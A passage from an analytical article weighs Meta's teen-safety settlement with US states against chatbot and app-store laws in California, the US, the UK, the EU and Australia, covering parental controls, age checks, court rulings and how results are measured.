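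The criticism is mostly right but slightly overstated. Meta has to measure regularly how often teenagers see inappropriate content and have harmful experiences, and the auditor can get those figures. But the settlement largely relies on Meta's own definitions of what is inappropriate or harmful, and doesn't say how low the figures should be. Cooper also noted that the settlement doesn't stop the states and the auditor from adding measures of harm to their work plan. Its value will therefore depend a good deal on that plan, which the public may never see.

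### Payments that depend on rivals

Meta will pay about 70% of the money whatever happens, roughly $12.7 billion over ten years. It will pay the remaining $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night block and age checks, and each pays a matching amount, according to Meta (2026). The rivals could take on the rules by settling with the states, by agreeing voluntarily, or because a law requires it. If they do, Meta's night block grows to run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and its time limit falls to one hour per app. Both measures would then last ten years instead of five. (For a teenager who splits her time evenly between Facebook and Instagram, an hour on each is still two hours.)

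Competition is a good argument for tying companies together like this. The California State Assembly paper cites the researchers Zach Rausch and Jonathan Haidt, who think social media companies are in a race to the bottom because a company that makes its product less compelling loses users to those that don't. Meta similarly argues that teenagers restricted on one app move to another. Cooper thinks this argument concedes more than Meta intended, since it suggests that young people feel they have to keep scrolling somewhere.

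The money also gives states a financial interest in how they treat Meta's competitors. California's share could be $1.5 billion or $2.1 billion, depending on what YouTube and TikTok do. EFF objects that this rewards states for suing or regulating those companies until they adopt the same restrictions. Platformer argues that Congress, not a "social media cartel", should decide whether apps may send teenagers notifications late at night. Lawrence calls the deal a Trojan horse because it may let the industry write its own rules and make it harder to start a different kind of social network.

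### Too much power for parents, or too much work?

Meta says the agreement will "empower parents". Two of its critics object to the parental role for almost opposite reasons.

EFF, a digital rights group, thinks the settlement gives parents and Meta too much control over teenagers. It likes time limits, scheduled breaks and chronological feeds as optional tools for people of any age, but objects to imposing them on teenagers, some of whom use social media for research, campaigning or work at odd hours. A teenager with supportive parents may manage well enough under supervision, but one whose home isn't safe has to accept either the restrictions or the monitoring.

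Meetali Jain, who runs Tech Justice Law, thinks the settlement leaves parents too much work. She told Bansal and Hendrix that it relies on parental controls instead of changing the algorithms that keep children on the apps. In the discussion with Hendrix, she said that companies have always found it convenient to make parents police their children's safety, and that years of practice have shown that the controls don't work.

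Both complaints can be true, because a tool can give parents more power and also more work. A mother with a supervision dashboard can see who messages her son, which may be more than he should have to reveal. She also has to check the dashboard, understand it and decide what to do, and she still can't change how Instagram ranks his feed beyond choosing the chronological version. Jain wants Meta to build more protection into the product for every teenager, while EFF wants teenagers to decide more for themselves.

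Jain's criticism is weakest on the time limit and the night block, which need no work from parents, and strongest on the personalised feed, which stays on unless somebody turns it off. The Knight-Georgetown Institute praises the limits for being part of the default experience, but says the feed gives young people "another setting to manage". It notes that European users have had an optional non-personalised feed for years, with no measurable improvement in young people's wellbeing. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University points out in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) that users also tend to dislike chronological feeds. She would have let users pick the topics and people they want to see.

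The groups also disagree about adults' privacy. Josh Golin of Fairplay welcomed the age checks on the grounds that Meta can identify minors without infringing on adults' privacy. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026) says nobody will have to submit a government identity document. EFF regards the checks as a threat to everyone's privacy and anonymity. The disagreement is largely about what counts as an intrusion. Meta can estimate most people's ages from data it already has, so few adults may have to upload anything, but making those estimates requires it to keep analysing their behaviour.

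EFF's most specific worry is about what content the settlement could keep from teenagers. Meta has used its rules on restricted goods to remove information about abortion medication, and its nudity rules to remove posts about breast cancer. Those rules now help define what teenagers can't see, and the states can enforce the settlement. An attorney general who thinks a page about contraception is inappropriate could pressure Meta to hide it. No state has done so, but the settlement lasts ten years, and states may have new attorneys general in that time.

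### Who has to act under the main laws

The settlement covers two social media apps. The laws and bills below apply more broadly, several of them to chatbots. They are listed roughly by how much they leave to parents, from least to most.

| Measure | Who has to act | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Chatbot company | Disclose that a companion chatbot is AI, and have a protocol for suicidal users | In force since January 2026 |
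| California's AB 1988, AB 2023, SB 300 and SB 1119 | Mainly chatbot companies | Tighter restrictions on companion chatbots | Before the legislature in March 2026 |
| GUARD Act (US Senate bill) | Chatbot company | Check ages and keep minors off AI companions | Introduced in October 2025 |
| Australia's codes on AI companions | Chatbot company | Check ages and keep sexual and self-harm material from minors | In force since March 2026 |
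| UK Online Safety Act | Online service | Assess risks to children and protect them from the most harmful content | Children's duties in force since July 2025 |
| EU guidelines under the Digital Services Act | Online platform | Make accounts private and turn off features that drive excessive use, by default | Published in July 2025; not binding in themselves |
| California SB 976 | Social media company, unless a parent consents | No addictive feeds for minors without a parent's consent | Partly blocked |
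| CHAT Act (US Senate bill) | Chatbot company and parent | A parent's consent and a linked account before a minor uses an AI companion | Introduced in September 2025 |
| California AB 1043 | Whoever sets up the device, then the operating system, app store and app | Pass the user's age bracket to apps | Starts in January 2027 |
| App-store laws in Utah, Texas and Louisiana | App store and parent | Verify ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app | Passed in 2025; a judge blocked the Texas law that December |

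SB 243 is the clearest example of a law whose duties for chatbot companies don't depend on parents. A company must tell users they are talking to AI if they might reasonably think otherwise. It must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts that includes referring users to crisis services. When it knows a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a company's violation of the law can sue.

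The British and European rules don't fit chatbots as well. Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act mainly for search engines, pornography sites and services where people share material, so a chatbot that people use alone could fall outside it. The government said in February 2026 that it would close this gap. The EU's guidelines apply to platforms that spread users' content, so they cover a chatbot inside Instagram more clearly than they cover Claude. The guidelines treat parental controls as an addition to safe design, not a replacement for it, which is close to Bernstein's position.

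Australia's separate ban on social media accounts for under-16s gives parents the least say, because they can't consent to an exception. It also shows a limit of placing duties on particular companies. Traffic through virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide the country a user is in, rose 170% on the ban's first day, and some teenagers moved to exempt apps with fewer safety controls, according to the California State Assembly paper. When Britain's rules took effect, VPN sign-ups rose 1,400% within hours. Adults also had reasons to avoid an age check, so these percentages don't show how many of the users were children.

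### From the app to the app store

Some laws move duties from one company to another. Meta has pressed for laws that would make app stores verify ages and ask parents to approve a teenager's downloads. It repeated the request in the same announcement where it accepted age checks of its own.

There is a reasonable case for a single age check. It would spare parents some work, reduce the number of companies that need to collect identity documents, and give small developers age information they couldn't get themselves. But it would also save Meta money and let it blame Apple or Google for a wrong age. Each company has taken a position that would leave most of the work to others. Meta, Snap and X supported the Utah law. Apple and Google opposed this approach, and Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, called the governor of Texas to argue against that state's version.

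The Utah and Texas laws move work between companies and also add work for parents, who have to approve each download and approve again after significant changes to an app. If a teenager has 40 apps that each change significantly once a year, the parent gets 40 additional requests a year. Parents may stop reading these requests, just as users may stop reading permission prompts from AI agents.

Under California's AB 1043, which Google and Meta both supported, the person who sets up a device gives the user's age, and the operating system and app stores tell apps which age bracket the user is in. Nobody has to approve downloads. This takes the job of asking for ages away from apps. But according to the California State Assembly paper, the law treats an app that receives this signal as actually knowing the user's age. A chatbot company that learns a user is 14 will therefore have to give her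 the extra protections SB 243 reserves for known minors.

The age signal is only as accurate as the age someone typed in. Pew Research Center found that 60% of parents with a child under 12 say the child uses a smartphone, most often the parent's own. Every app on a mother's phone would receive an adult signal even when her eight-year-old was using it. Rules that apply only to app stores also don't cover chatbots that teenagers open in a browser, so these rules can't replace an app's own checks.

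### What courts have blocked

The First Amendment limits what American states can require. NetChoice, a trade association for online businesses, has challenged two of California's laws, and the courts have blocked parts of both while the cases continue:

| Law | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Age-Appropriate Design Code Act (2022) | Risk assessments, and rules on manipulative design, profiling and data minimisation | Age estimation and limits on location data |
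| SB 976 (2024) | Rules on notifications and like counts, and yearly disclosure of how many minors use a service | The rest, including limits on addictive feeds |

These rulings aren't final, and they don't show that every similar law will fail. The Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that Texas could make pornography sites verify ages, but that case was about material minors have no right to see. The judge who blocked the Texas app-store law thought it reached much further. He compared it to making every bookshop check customers' ages at the door and get parents' consent before a child could come in.

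A settlement largely avoids this problem. Courts stopped California from enforcing its rules on notifications and like counts, and Meta then agreed to mute notifications and hide likes for teenagers in almost every state. Zweifel-Keegan writes that the settlement secured a framework lawmakers had long wanted "but could not require". Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jackson that users whose access the settlement restricts may have no legal way to challenge it.

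That is convenient for states but a little troubling. A teenager who wants to read something at 1 a.m. had no part in the negotiations, in which Meta gave up free speech arguments that also protected her. But she would have had no part in a trial either, and Meta's lawyers weren't defending teenagers' rights out of principle.

Courts haven't settled how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, so rules on a chatbot's design may be easier to defend than rules on its output. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that Section 230, a federal statute, doesn't automatically protect social media companies from claims about the design of their products. The ruling wasn't about the First Amendment, but it rests on a similar distinction between design and content.

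### Which rules require proof of results

These rules vary a lot in how much they require. A company can comply with many of them by showing that a tool exists. Showing that the tool works is harder, and showing that children are better off is harder still.

| Rule | What the company has to show | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| App-store consent laws | That it checked ages and asked for consent | State authorities, if they investigate |
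| SB 243 | Its suicide protocol, and from July 2027 how many crisis referrals it made | The public |
| Meta settlement, age checks | Error rates below fixed limits | The auditor and the states |
| Meta settlement, harmful content | How often teenagers encounter it, with no target | The auditor and the states |
| Meta settlement, parental supervision | That it encourages parents to enrol, with no target | The auditor and the states |
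| Digital Services Act, for the largest platforms | A yearly risk assessment and an independent audit | The public, apart from confidential parts |

Only the age checks in Meta's settlement must meet a published numerical standard for accuracy. The six-hour deadline for answering reports is also a firm target, but it doesn't ensure that the replies are useful.

SB 243's count of crisis referrals is a weaker measure of results than it seems, because it can rise just because more users are in distress. The same is true of OpenAI's figures on the hotlines it displays. The count would be more informative alongside an estimate of how many conversations needed a referral, but the law doesn't require one.

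American courts have made stronger reporting rules harder to pass. The California provisions they blocked include one that would have made companies assess risks to children and another that would have made them disclose how many minors use their services. Without that number, nobody can calculate the adoption rate for safety settings. European law requires public risk assessments and audits, but a platform can write a careful assessment and still be wrong about how its product affects teenagers.

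Arturo Bejar, who tested Instagram's safety tools, told Bansal and Hendrix that companies should have "effectiveness obligations". Someone independent would measure the harm young people experience, and the company would have to reduce it. For example, a regulator could survey a random sample of teenagers every few months about unwanted contact on Instagram. If 12% (an invented figure) had received a sexual message from a stranger in the past week, Meta might have a year to halve that by whatever method it chose. This would be harder for depression or sleep, which depend on many things besides an app, such as exams, and a company shouldn't be fined for those.

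Others want proof that a product is safe before children can use it. 5Rights' *Meta settles in landmark child safety trial* calls for independent certification, similar to the safety tests toys must pass before they go on sale. In 2025, California's legislature passed a bill close to this for chatbots, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, among other things. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he thought it might keep minors from using such products altogether. His concern was reasonable, since no company can promise that a language model will never say something harmful, and the cheapest way to comply might be to shut teenagers out, as Character.AI did with open-ended chat.
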